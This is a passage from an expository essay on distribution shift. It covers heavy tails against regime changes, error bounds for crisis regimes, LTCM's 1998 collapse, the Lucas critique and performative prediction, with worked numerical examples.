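The height of the normal curve at x standard deviations from the mean is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the curve is about 54.6 times as high at one standard deviation as at three. Tripling the volatility makes the curve three times as wide and a third as high. The loss is therefore 54.6/3, or about 18, times as likely if volatility has tripled. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a change rise from 1:999 to about 18:999, a probability of 1.8 percent. In the other 98 percent of such cases, the fund has had bad luck.

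Even so, the fund should not ignore the loss. The probability of another loss at least as large next month has risen from about 0.15 to 0.43 percent. If the fund loses exactly three standard deviations again, the probability of a change is 26 percent, and after a third such month, with total losses of nine standard deviations, it is 86 percent. Hamilton's method makes the same kind of calculation with each new observation, and also allows for the chance that the new regime has ended.

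A single loss of ten standard deviations would settle the question immediately, because it is about 7 × 10¹⁸ times more likely if volatility has tripled than if it has not changed. But the fund would learn of the change only after losing the money.

### Heavy tails or changes of regime

The ten-standard-deviation loss is conclusive only because the example assumes a normal distribution. Extreme results are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of a loss larger than x often falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. With an index of 4, a loss of ten standard deviations is about 16 times rarer than one of five, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer under a normal distribution.

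Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom is a common heavy-tailed choice, with a tail index of 4. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reports that academics and practitioners often use a model based on it. If this distribution replaces the normal one in the example, with the same standard deviation, a ten-standard-deviation loss is only 56 times as likely after volatility has tripled as before. Seeing such a loss then raises the probability of a change in volatility to only 5 percent.

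The assumed distribution also affects how rare a crisis seems. The newspaper article *Crash* (Marshall, 1998) quotes Michael Mussa, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who described the market movements of August 1998 that brought down LTCM as "ten standard deviations out in the distribution" and as an event that a model would predict once in a thousand years. These descriptions are incompatible if monthly losses follow a normal distribution. A once-in-a-thousand-years loss would then be about 3.8 standard deviations, and a loss of ten standard deviations would occur about once in 10²² years. Under the t-distribution, a loss of ten standard deviations occurs about once in 1,150 years.

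Benoit Mandelbrot's *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963) made the classic case for heavy tails. Price changes included so many outliers that a normal curve with the same variance was much lower and flatter than the data. Mandelbrot proposed a family of distributions with a tail index below 2, which Mandelbrot (2001) recalls applying to cotton, other commodities, some securities and some interest rates. An index below 2 means the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past data does not converge as more data is added. Later research supports heavy tails but not infinite variance. Martin Sewell's *Stylized Facts* quotes an index between 2 and 5.

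*Fat Tails in Financial Return Distributions Revisited* (2019) used Korean stocks to test whether these tails simply result from mixing calm and turbulent periods. The tails were heavy both before and after the country's 1997 currency crisis. They were still heavy after the researchers adjusted for volatility clustering, the tendency of large price changes to follow one another.

The objection is still partly right, because mixing normal distributions with different standard deviations produces heavy tails. Suppose monthly results are always normal, but the standard deviation is 1 in nine months out of ten and 3 in the other. The standard deviation over all months is about 1.34, and losses of more than three times that amount occur in 0.9 percent of months, nearly seven times as often as under a single normal distribution. *On the Distribution of Stock Price Differences* makes a similar point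 about trading activity. Price changes over a fixed number of transactions may be normal even if changes over a fixed time are heavy-tailed, because the number of transactions in that time varies.

A histogram of past results therefore cannot show which explanation is right. The order of the results is more informative, because turbulent months come in runs if there are regimes, while independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution would scatter them at random. *Modeling Regime Structure and Informational Drivers of Stock Market Volatility* (2025) divided a measure of stock market volatility into distinct periods based on how it changed over time, and found breaks around the Asian crisis of 1997, the financial crisis of 2008, the European debt crisis and the start of the pandemic.

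*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* makes another argument for a separate regime. Falls in the Dow Jones index of up to about 15 percent, measured from peak to trough, fit an exponential distribution with a scale of 2 percent. Larger falls do not fit this distribution, under which only about one fall in 3 million would exceed 30 percent. But an exponential distribution has a thinner tail than Mandelbrot's, so the misfit alone does not rule out a single heavy-tailed distribution.

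Both explanations can be right. *Modeling Regime Structure and Informational Drivers of Stock Market Volatility* also found heavy tails within the separate periods. The tail index itself can change, and *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (2020) cites evidence of this in Asian stock indices, US shares and German government bond futures.

How a crisis is classified can then depend on a technical choice. *Two Faces of Financial Chaos* (2026) fits a model with calm, turbulent and highly chaotic regimes, each of which can include short bursts. If each regime has its own tail index, the model treats the market peak of March 2020 as a burst within the turbulent regime, with only a 25 percent probability that the highly chaotic regime had begun. If all three regimes share one index, the best-fitting model puts the same month in the highly chaotic regime.

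The explanation for a large loss affects what a firm should do next. If the loss was an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, it gives no information about next month. The firm should have held enough capital for such losses all along, and selling now does not make up for a failure to do so. If the regime has changed, further large losses are likely and the firm should reduce its positions quickly. The relevant data are the whole record if the distribution is stable and heavy-tailed, earlier crises if a past regime has returned, and only the period since the change if the break is permanent.

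Before a loss, the choice between the two explanations matters less, because under either one a firm needs more capital than a normal distribution fitted to calm months would suggest. A firm with little debt can also wait for more evidence, but one with as much leverage as LTCM could lose all its capital long before it can tell which explanation is right.

### Error bounds when the next crisis has no known date

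Poudel applies the regime model to the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. The analysis assumes that there are two regimes, calm and crisis, that each has a fixed distribution, that the probabilities of switching are constant, and that the present is calm. Let π be the share of crisis cases in the training data and p the probability that the next period is a crisis. Then:

future error − error on the training mix = (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

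This follows because both errors on the left are weighted averages of the same two error rates. Suppose a model is wrong 30 percent of the time in calm periods and 50 percent in crises. If 5 percent of the training data come from crises and p is 20 percent, the error rises from 31 to 34 percent. The bound replaces the difference between the two error rates with ½d + λ, calculated for the calm and crisis data, so that it applies to every model of the chosen form.

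If the training data contain no crisis, adding more calm days cannot solve the problem. Poudel constructs two possible worlds with identical calm periods but different crises. Any learning method will, in at least one of these worlds, have an expected error at least p × ½d above the lowest possible, however many calm days it is trained on. If the training data do include crises, this unavoidable extra error shrinks slowly as the record grows. Because regimes persist, neighboring days largely repeat the same information, so the bound depends on the number of blocks of days long enough to be nearly independent. If a calm day has a 1 percent chance of being followed by a crisis, and a crisis day has a 4 percent chance of being followed by calm, eight years of daily data contain only ten such blocks.

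In the financial test, Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether a stock index would rise or fall the next day, then evaluated them on the following two years. The test covered 84 such periods across ten indices. Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart: half the divergence between them averaged 0.93.

The rank correlation of 0.73 between the penalty calculated in hindsight and the loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Both quantities contain the difference between the old and new shares of crisis days, so they would tend to rise together even if the divergence were uninformative. Poudel also calculated the loss by weighting the later period's error rates on calm and crisis days by the old and new shares, not by comparing the models' accuracy before and after. This leaves out any change within a regime, such as a crisis unlike earlier ones.

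The estimate from training data alone had a correlation of only 0.08, but this doesn't prove that the share of crisis days is unpredictable. The estimate used the probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day, but the outcome depended on the share of crisis days over two years. With the switching rates above, that probability is 1 percent, while the share averages 20 percent in the long run. A direct forecast of the share might do better, but Hamilton notes that records often contain few switches between regimes, which makes it hard to estimate what determines the probability of a switch.

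## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

LTCM's partners also based their risk estimates on a short record, five years of data that contained no month like August 1998. In August 1997 the fund managed $126 billion of assets, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital. Interest-rate swaps were among its main tools, and by the time of the crisis it held about 10,000 of them. In such a swap, one party pays the other a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum for a set number of years and receives a floating rate, which follows short-term market rates. The notional sum itself never changes hands. The swap spread is the fixed rate minus the yield of a government bond of similar maturity in the same currency.

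### A trade on the swap spread

MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* describes a $5 billion trade that gained if the swap spread rose. A trade of this type has two parts, shown here with invented interest rates:

- The fund buys $5 billion of government bonds that yield 6 percent. It borrows nearly the whole price at 5.2 percent and hands over the bonds as collateral. The lender holds back a small part of the price, called a haircut, in case the bonds lose value.
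- The fund enters a swap with a notional sum of $5 billion. It pays a fixed 6.2 percent and receives a floating rate, which is now 5.5 percent.

The swap spread is 0.2 percentage points, and the yearly income is:

6 − 5.2 − 6.2 + 5.5 = 0.1 percent of $5 billion, or $5 million

A general rise in interest rates lowers the value of the bonds but raises the value of the swap by about as much, because the fund still pays a fixed rate that is now below the market rate. The fund remains exposed to changes in the spread. If the bonds lose 7 percent of their price when their yield rises by one percentage point, the fund gains or loses about $3.5 million for each basis point of change in the spread.

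LTCM committed $100–125 million of its own capital to the trade that MacKenzie describes, with about $50 million covering the haircut and $50–75 million held in reserve against adverse price movements. Its leverage was between 40 and 50 to 1. The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7 percent of the position but 28–35 percent of the capital. Each basis point of movement changed the position's value by $3.5 million, so the reserve would have covered an adverse move of 14 to 21 basis points.

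If a trader holds such a position until the bonds mature and the swap expires, changes in the spread cancel out. The fund in the example then makes a profit if the floating rate exceeds its borrowing rate by more than 0.2 points on average, but it has to be able to finance the position until the end. According to Hanson, Malkhozov and Venter (2022), the expected return on swap-spread trades includes a premium for the risk that future imbalances between supply and demand will move the spread. Part of the profit in calm years therefore compensates traders for bearing losses in other years.

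Duarte, Longstaff and Yu found that many kinds of bond arbitrage had positively skewed returns, meaning that the extreme results were more often large gains than large losses. Critics often compare such strategies to picking up nickels in front of a steamroller, which the findings suggest is too harsh for many of them. The strategies that took the most skill also earned more than their exposure to stock and bond markets could explain, even after typical hedge fund fees. These results concern the trades themselves, not a fund's ability to finance them.

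In the summer of 1998 LTCM held the opposite position in the United States and Britain. It received the fixed rate on swaps and had sold government bonds short, so it would gain if the spread narrowed. The American spread rose from an average of 41 basis points in June and July to 64 in September, and the British spread rose from 52 to 92. At the sensitivity assumed above, the American rise of 23 basis points would cost about $80 million on a $5 billion position, more than the reserve in the earlier trade.

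### The risk model

The partners expected the American swap spread to average about 30 basis points, so at 41 it already looked wide. If they were right, a bet on narrowing was attractive. They also had to estimate how far the spread might move the other way, and how often their other positions would lose money at the same time:

| | Observed before the crisis | Assumed in the model | In the crisis |
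|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap spread | Standard deviation of 12 basis points a year | 15 basis points a year | Average rose by 23 basis points between June–July and September |
| Correlation between positions | 0.1 or less | About 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| Value of the fund | Volatility of 11% a year | 14.5% a year | Loss of 44% in August |

If monthly changes are independent, a standard deviation of 15 basis points a year is about 7 basis points over two and a half months. The rise in the spread was therefore more than three standard deviations, even with the partners' margin of safety.

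LTCM had told its investors to expect volatility of 20 percent a year, so both the model and the results looked reassuring. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the fund maintained that it was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 index of American shares. The model's 14.5 percent is consistent with that claim, since Edwards (1999), in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, calculated a standard deviation of 13.2 percent a year for the index from 1989 to August 1998.

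The safety margins were smaller than they appear. For 20 equal positions, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the modelled risk by 52 percent. Also raising every standard deviation by a quarter, as the partners did for the dollar swap spread, increases it by about 90 percent in total. On those assumptions, the fund's estimated volatility without the adjustments would have been about 7.6 percent. Its actual volatility was 11 percent, so part of the safety margin was used up before the crisis began. The comparison is rough, because LTCM's positions were not equal and the partners may have raised some estimates by less.

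### Stress tests

The partners also tested the portfolio against catastrophes too extreme for the risk model, such as a huge fall in share prices, a default by the Italian government, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of European monetary union. They did this because David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been associate director of the presidential task force that investigated the 1987 stock market crash, and several other partners had traded through it.

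Long-Term Capital Management estimated how each event would affect market prices and the fund's capital. It set money aside in case lenders suddenly demanded larger haircuts. It also bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default, and balanced the portfolio to limit the damage if monetary union failed.

These scenarios all begin with an identifiable event and follow its economic consequences. In August 1998 the fund lost money on positions that had almost no economic connection. The partners knew that investors might rush into safe assets and widen spreads. They assumed that other traders would limit the widening by buying the cheaper assets, but many of those traders held the same positions and were selling. The Working Group also found that neither LTCM nor its creditors had fully considered what would happen if someone had to liquidate the fund's positions in markets with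 few buyers.

### From the payout to the recapitalization

LTCM's investors earned 42.8 percent after fees in 1995, 40.8 percent in 1996 and 17.1 percent in 1997. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner, told MacKenzie that good opportunities had become much scarcer. In December 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which reduced its capital by 36 percent, to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions at the same size, so any given loss on them was now 1.56 times as large relative to the fund's capital.

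The table shows what happened to that capital, and what the leverage would have been at each date if assets had stayed at $125 billion, roughly their level at the end of August 1998:

| Date | Capital | Leverage on $125 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997, before the payout | $7.5 billion | 17 to 1 |
| After the payout | $4.8 billion | 26 to 1 |
| July 31, 1998 | $4.1 billion | 30 to 1 |
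| August 31, 1998 | $2.3 billion | 54 to 1 |
| Mid-September 1998 | $0.6 billion | 208 to 1 |

After the payout, losses reduced the fund's capital, so its leverage rose even though it had not decided to borrow more. The fund could return to its earlier leverage only by selling assets or finding new investors.

On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payment on 281 billion rubles of government debt, worth about $13.5 billion. Traders had known the country was in trouble, but many expected the government to print rubles to pay its ruble debts. Russia also imposed a three-month moratorium on its banks' foreign obligations. Foreign investors had contracts with those banks to protect themselves against a fall in the ruble, and this protection now failed. American shares rose that day, and LTCM's own losses in Russia were modest. Over the following days, however, firms with Russian losses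 sold other assets to raise cash, and investors moved into the safest bonds.

LTCM lost $550 million on Friday, August 21, about 13 percent of its capital at the end of July. Swap spreads widened sharply in the United States and Britain that day, and two telecommunications companies, Ciena and Tellabs, called off a merger on which LTCM had bet heavily. LTCM lost $1.8 billion over the whole month, or 44 percent of its capital.

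The fund could still survive these losses. *Arbitrage* puts its working capital at about $4 billion, including a barely used credit line of $900 million, and only $2.1 billion of this was financing positions. LTCM had also required investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years. On September 2 Meriwether sent them a fax that reported the losses and invited them to invest more, because the wide spreads offered unusually good opportunities. The fax was on the internet within minutes, and traders began to expect the fund to fail.

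The three-year rule did not bind the banks on the other side of LTCM's trades. LTCM's contracts required whichever party was losing on a trade to hand over collateral as market prices moved. Some of the largest payments were on stock index options. In 1997, the prices of five-year S&P 500 options implied annual volatility of 20 percent or more, although the index's actual volatility had been 10–13 percent for several years. LTCM sold such options and hedged them, expecting to profit if the index was less volatile than their prices implied. But average implied volatility rose from 23 percent in June and July 1998 to 30.3 percent in September. LTCM had to provide more collateral immediately, while its profit depended on the index's volatility over five years.

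Few people were trading these options in September, so they had no clear market price. The banks had a reason to choose a high one, because if LTCM defaulted, a bank that had bought options would lose its contract but keep the collateral. LTCM could dispute a valuation by asking three other dealers for prices, but those dealers also expected the fund to fail. Rosenfeld estimated that unfavorable valuations of index options cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

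By September 21 Bear Stearns, the firm that handled LTCM's trades, had demanded collateral for possible settlement losses, and another adverse market move could have made the fund default within two days. LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners $3–5 billion in total. Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG offered to take over the fund in a deal that would have left LTCM's own partners with 5 percent. Meriwether turned them down, saying there was too little time to get the necessary approvals. On September 23 fourteen firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion, which left the previous owners with about $400 million.

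### How much correlation explains

A common explanation for the August loss is that correlations jumped from 0.1 or less to about 0.7, so LTCM was much less diversified than it had seemed.

A volatility of 14.5 percent a year is 14.5/√12, or about 4.2 percent a month. The loss of 44 percent was therefore about 10.5 modelled standard deviations. The risk of 20 equal positions is proportional to √(1 + 19 × r), so raising the correlation r from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies it by:

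√(1 + 19 × 0.7) / √(1 + 19 × 0.3) = √(14.3 / 6.7) = 1.46

The monthly standard deviation rises to 6.1 percent, but the loss is still about 7 standard deviations. The number of positions makes little difference, because the multiplier is 1.31 for five positions and cannot exceed 1.53 for any number. Index options and swap spreads accounted for about two-thirds of LTCM's losses, so its portfolio may have behaved more like a few positions than 20.

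Even if all 20 positions had been perfectly correlated, a month in which each lost one modelled standard deviation would have reduced the fund's capital by only 7.2 percent. For the fund to lose 44 percent, the average position had to lose about six modelled standard deviations. The individual positions must therefore have become much more volatile. Under a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the fund's volatility would have to be 4.5 times what the model assumed for a 44 percent loss to be a one-in-a-hundred month. The higher correlation accounts for a factor of 1.46, which leaves a factor of about 3.1 for the increase in the positions' own volatility.

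A small fall in the correlation between two assets can triple the volatility of a convergence trade. If the assets have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the difference between them is proportional to √(1 − r), where r here is the correlation between the two assets. It triples when r falls from 0.99 to 0.91. LTCM needed the assets within each trade to be highly correlated, and it also needed low correlations between different trades. The figures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 are only for correlations between trades.

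LTCM's losses also depended on the direction of the moves, since highly correlated positions can all gain together and a higher standard deviation by itself makes large gains as likely as large losses. One bad month does not prove that the average result had changed, but LTCM had already lost about 15 percent of its capital by the end of July and lost most of what remained in September. The Working Group pointed out that the fund's positions were spread across the world but relied on much the same strategy, a bet that the extra returns on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

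These calculations assume that the modelled volatility of 14.5 percent applied in August 1998, although MacKenzie does not date the figure. If it dates from before the payout, the same positions on the $4.1 billion of capital left in July would have had a modelled volatility of about 26.5 percent. The August loss would then be 5.7 standard deviations, or 3.9 with a correlation of 0.7. Under a normal distribution, even a loss of 3.9 standard deviations would be expected less than once in 20,000 months, although a heavy-tailed distribution would make it less surprising. The payout may therefore explain more of the apparent surprise than the correlations do.

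### Was the risk model to blame?

Feridun's *Value at Risk* (2005) attributes LTCM's failure primarily to its value-at-risk system. The system's estimate was far too low. With a standard deviation of 4.2 percent and a mean of zero, monthly value-at-risk at the 99 percent confidence level is 9.8 percent of capital, less than a quarter of what the fund lost in August. But Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* acknowledges that other institutions' losses also exceeded their value-at-risk that year.

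Jorion (2000) argues that LTCM failed because it relied on a short history, concentrated its risks, and used the same covariance matrix to choose its positions and to measure their risk. A covariance matrix is a table that combines the standard deviations and correlations of a set of assets. Using the same matrix for both purposes makes the measured risk too low, because a fund tends to choose positions whose risk the matrix understates.

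Suppose two uncorrelated trades have the same expected profit and the same true standard deviation of 10, but a short sample gives estimates of 8 and 12. A fund that puts half its money in each has an estimated standard deviation of 7.2, close to the true 7.1. If the fund instead uses the estimates to find the mix with the lowest risk, it puts 69 percent in the first trade. The estimated standard deviation falls to 6.7, but the true one rises to 7.6, because the fund has put the most money in the trade whose risk it underestimates. With dozens of positions, many more of these errors can distort the mix, and leverage multiplies the gap between estimated and true risk.

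How much this affected LTCM depends on how the partners chose their trades. *Arbitrage*, which relies heavily on interviews with them, describes the models as a guide to strategy and notes that many of the price differences were visible without sophisticated mathematics. Meriwether also wanted to know why a price difference existed before he would trade on it. This weakens the charge that the partners blindly followed an optimizer. But a similar bias can arise without an optimizer, because traders who take larger positions in recently calm spreads are also selecting for optimistic estimates.

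A longer price history would have helped LTCM mainly if the partners had looked at the crisis months separately and asked whether the fund could survive one. The Working Group criticized models built only on very recent prices, which can underestimate both the size of shocks and how closely they are correlated. But if one month in a hundred of a much longer record were a crisis with 4.5 times the normal volatility, the standard deviation over the whole record would be only 9 percent higher than in the calm months, because the calm months would dominate the average.

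The partners needed no further data to test what would happen if every position lost money at once. If all 20 equal positions had lost three modelled standard deviations in one month, the fund would have lost about 22 percent of its capital. That is half the actual loss, but the test would have shown the partners how much they depended on some positions holding up when others lost money.

### Leverage

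The August loss was only about 1.4 percent of LTCM's assets. The Working Group treated excessive leverage as the main policy issue, and its recommendations focused on how lenders and regulators could limit it.

*Arbitrage* objects that this explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not what happened to it. MacKenzie compares it to explaining a plane crash by the fact that the plane had left the ground. Convergence trades depend on borrowing, and LTCM's leverage had ranged between 14 and 31 to 1 from June 1994 to December 1997 without disaster. Nor was its ratio unusual among large financial firms. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, compared it with four securities firms:

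| Firm | Assets for each dollar of capital |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $34 |
| Merrill Lynch | $30 |
| LTCM | $28 |
| Lehman Brothers | $28 |
| Morgan Stanley Dean Witter | $22 |

A simple leverage ratio is a poor measure of risk, however, because it treats all assets alike. The US securities regulator told GAO that the securities firms' assets were less volatile than LTCM's. Those firms also tended to have more varied sources of income and funding, although they had higher fixed costs. LTCM was an outlier among hedge funds. About 70 percent of hedge funds used leverage, and most of those had a ratio below 2 to 1.

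MacKenzie is right about the cause of the price movements. LTCM's leverage cannot explain why Russia defaulted or why investors everywhere suddenly wanted safe bonds. But the partners could influence whether the fund survived those movements. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion and held the same positions, it would have lost 26 percent of its capital in August instead of 44 percent. Even with the same dollar losses in September, it would have had about $3.1 billion at the time of the rescue. The September losses might also have been smaller, since banks would have had less reason to expect the fund to default.

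The partners would have had to accept lower returns for that protection. The payout let the remaining investors earn more per dollar invested from the same trades while profits were falling. The partners could do this because their creditors did not stop them. GAO found that banks and securities firms had failed to enforce their own standards, and LTCM had negotiated terms that required no initial collateral on some trades. Regulators told GAO that lenders had relied too much on the partners' reputations and had competed for the fund's business.

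### A temporary change

Meriwether told MacKenzie that the "nature of the world had changed, and we hadn't recognized it." For at least one of LTCM's trades, the change was temporary. Royal Dutch and Shell shared the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40, so their shares should have kept a fixed relative price. In 1997, however, Royal Dutch shares traded at a premium of about 8 percent to that price. LTCM sold them short and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to reduce the premium. During the crisis the premium at times exceeded 17 percent, but by spring 2001 it had vanished.

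Suppose a trader had sold $100 of Royal Dutch and bought $100 of Shell at a premium of 8 percent, and Shell's price then stayed the same. At a premium of 17 percent, the trader would have been down $8.30. Once the premium vanished, the trader would have been up $7.40, before the cost of financing the position for several years, which dividends did not cover. A trader with less than $8.30 of capital for each $100 would have gone bankrupt before the premium vanished.

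The rest of the portfolio also seems to have partly recovered. Edwards, writing in early 1999, cites a report that LTCM had made more than $700 million since the rescue, or about 17 percent of its capital after the new investment. It helped that the new owners had the money to hold the positions and wind them down slowly, and that an emergency interest-rate cut by the Federal Reserve on October 15 had begun to restore confidence.

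Royal Dutch and Shell are also an unusually favorable example, because a contract fixed how the two companies shared their income. Nothing similar fixed the American swap spread at 30 basis points. The partners estimated that figure from past data and judgment. Hanson and colleagues found that shifts in the demand for swaps and in dealers' willingness to supply them contributed about equally to changes in swap spreads. A lasting shift in either could permanently change the average spread.

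Severe disruptions have recurred in some of the same markets. Kashyap, Stein and colleagues (2025) cite the turmoil in the US Treasury market in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, as an example of the risks that remain. This recurrence is more consistent with a temporary crisis regime that can return than with a permanent break in 1998, although two episodes are too few to estimate how often it returns.

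In September 1998, LTCM could not safely treat the change as either permanent or temporary. If the partners had treated it as permanent and re-estimated their model so that August was a one-in-a-hundred month, the modelled volatility would have risen from 14.5 to about 65 percent a year. To bring it back down, they would have had to sell more than three-quarters of their positions when hardly anyone was buying. If they treated the change as temporary, they had to hold the positions and keep meeting demands for collateral, but they no longer had enough capital to do so.

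## Change caused by the people who use the models

A performative shift is a change in the data that people cause by acting on a model's predictions. It differs from an outside shift, which would have happened even if nobody had acted on the model. Russia's default in August 1998 was an outside shift, since it would have happened whether or not any fund had a risk model. The selling that followed was performative, since many of the sellers had chosen similar trades by similar methods and some sold because their losses had reached a limit.

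A small firm cannot affect the size of an outside shift, but in a performative shift its own response is part of the cause. Re-estimating the model and acting on the new estimates therefore changes the data again. Testing the model on held-out records from before it came into use cannot reveal this, because nobody had yet acted on its predictions.

### The Lucas critique

The classic argument about such shifts comes from Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). It concerns the statistical models of the economy that governments used to compare policies, and it has two premises:

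1. The equations of such a model describe people's decision rules, such as how much households spend out of a given income. People choose the rules that serve them best.
2. The best rule depends on how the things people have to forecast behave, such as prices, taxes and incomes.

People base their decisions on how they expect prices, taxes and similar conditions to behave. A new policy changes how those conditions behave, so people will change how they make decisions, and equations estimated under the old policy will not hold under the new one.

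Lucas used a tax credit for investment to show how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, and the company pays 14 percent a year for capital. Leaving out the tax on profits, a year's use costs the purchase price plus 14 percent, minus what the machine is worth afterward:

no credit: 100 × 1.14 − 85 = $29.00

permanent 10 percent credit: 90 × 1.14 − 76.50 = $26.10

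The permanent credit also lowers the value of the used machine, because next year's buyers can get a new one at a discount. A temporary credit might instead last only one year at a time and, when absent, have a one-in-five chance of returning the next year. A company that buys in a credit year pays $90 and later owns a machine worth the full $85, so a year's use costs $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, since the credit may return and reduce the machine's value. The temporary credit therefore saves $13.10, compared with $2.90 for the permanent one. Forecasters who treated every credit as permanent would underestimate the temporary credit's effect on investment by a factor of 4.5. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller factor if companies take longer than a year to adjust.

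Another of the examples concerns inflation. Suppose output rises above its trend by half a percent for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and that they expected 2 percent throughout the period of the data. The data then fit this equation:

output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

A government might conclude that inflation of 5 percent would keep output 1.5 percent above trend. But once people expect 5 percent, the constant changes from −1 to −2.5 and output returns to trend. This change in the constant is a location shift, the kind of change Clements and Hendry blame for most forecast failures. In Lucas's model the slope also shrinks if the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers then attribute a rise in their own price mainly to inflation.

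Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters adjusted the constants after a run of errors. His argument includes no general estimate of how far the coefficients will move. If people follow habits or fail to notice a new policy, an old equation may hold for years. Keynesian economists who tested for such changes in the coefficients doubted that these changes explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

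### Performative prediction

Lucas derives people's responses from their interests. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, take the response as given and ask what happens when a firm keeps retraining its model. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people act on the model with those parameters. The performative risk is the average error on the cases that the model itself helps to produce:

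PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

To retrain, the firm collects cases from D(θ) and finds the parameters with the lowest average error on those cases. If the result is θ again, the model is at a stable point, and further retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose θ is a published estimate of a typical home's value. The home would sell for $300,000 if nobody saw an estimate, but buyers and sellers move 15 percent of the way toward any estimate they see. With an estimate of $320,000, the home sells for $303,000. Retraining on that price gives an estimate of $303,000, retraining again gives $300,450, and the estimates approach the stable point of $300,000.

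Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that cases have to move to turn one into the other. In the example, each extra dollar on the estimate moves the sale price by 15 cents, so ε is 0.15.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes when the parameters or the data change.
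- γ is the least curvature that the error function can have. With more curvature, the error rises more steeply away from the best parameters, so those parameters move less when the data move.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. With squared errors, β equals γ, so the distance shrinks whenever ε is below 1.

When ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may never settle. For example, if a forecast of heavy traffic keeps every driver off a road and a forecast of light traffic fills it, each forecast will be wrong, and retraining will keep switching from one forecast to the other.

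A stable point can also be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, adapted here to loans. At an ordinary interest rate, 60 percent of a riskier group of borrowers would default and 40 percent of an equally large safer group. The bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and each 10 points of predicted risk above 50 percent add 3 points to the actual default rate. For the safer group, everything works in reverse. The riskier group's figures are:

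| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old loans | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable point | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest performative risk | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

At the stable point the forecast looks perfect, although the bank's charges cause 4.3 points of the defaults. The model with the lowest performative risk harms these borrowers even more by overstating their risk, and its error is lower because more extreme default rates are easier to predict. Neither criterion measures whether the bank's decisions are good. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two solutions are close when ε is small relative to γ, but this limits only the difference in parameters.

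The theory assumes that a given model produces the same distribution no matter when the firm uses it, which excludes outside shifts. It also assumes that a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this smoothness assumption takes the place of a theory of what people want. The assumption fits home buyers better than traders with loss limits, who may sell nothing until they reach the limit and then sell a great deal.

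### How copied trades spread losses in 1998

Traders had been imitating Meriwether's group since its days at Salomon Brothers. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that rivals watched which mortgage bonds Salomon bought and adjusted their own models until the bonds looked cheap in those models too. LTCM's profits attracted more imitators. In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a month from investors who had not been able to buy into LTCM.

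LTCM's rivals together held much of its portfolio, though none held all of it. *Arbitrage* calls these overlapping holdings a "superportfolio". The rivals' copying probably helped LTCM at first, because their purchases made prices converge faster.

These widely held positions began to cause losses when some holders sold them. Salomon's American arbitrage desk had lost about $200 million by June 1998, and on July 7 the firm announced it would close the desk. Another desk, which was not accountable for losses on the sales, sold the positions quickly. After the Russian default, a large British bank left the trade on sterling swap spreads because its managers disliked the volatility. Many hedge funds sold positions they expected to recover, fearing that their investors would withdraw money if losses grew.

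Value-at-risk models may have added to the selling. A trading desk that reaches its value-at-risk limit has to reduce its positions, and from 1996 regulators let banks use these models to calculate the capital they needed against market losses. When prices became more volatile, a bank might therefore have to sell or raise capital. MacKenzie presents the change in regulation only as a possible factor and notes that Jorion disputes it. The imitation explanation does not depend on this factor, since nervous managers and departing investors could force the same sales.

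### MacKenzie's test on price movements

A rush into safe assets and the closing of trades copied from LTCM usually move prices in the same direction, so most of the losses fit both explanations. MacKenzie looked for cases where the two explanations predict different results. If investors only wanted safety, similar spreads should have widened by similar amounts whether or not LTCM had bet on them. If traders were closing copied positions, spreads should have widened more where LTCM had bet on narrowing, and less, or not at all, where it had bet on widening.

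Average swap spreads, in basis points, followed the second pattern:

| Country | LTCM gained if the spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrowed | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrowed | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neither | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Widened | 17 | 23 | 6 |

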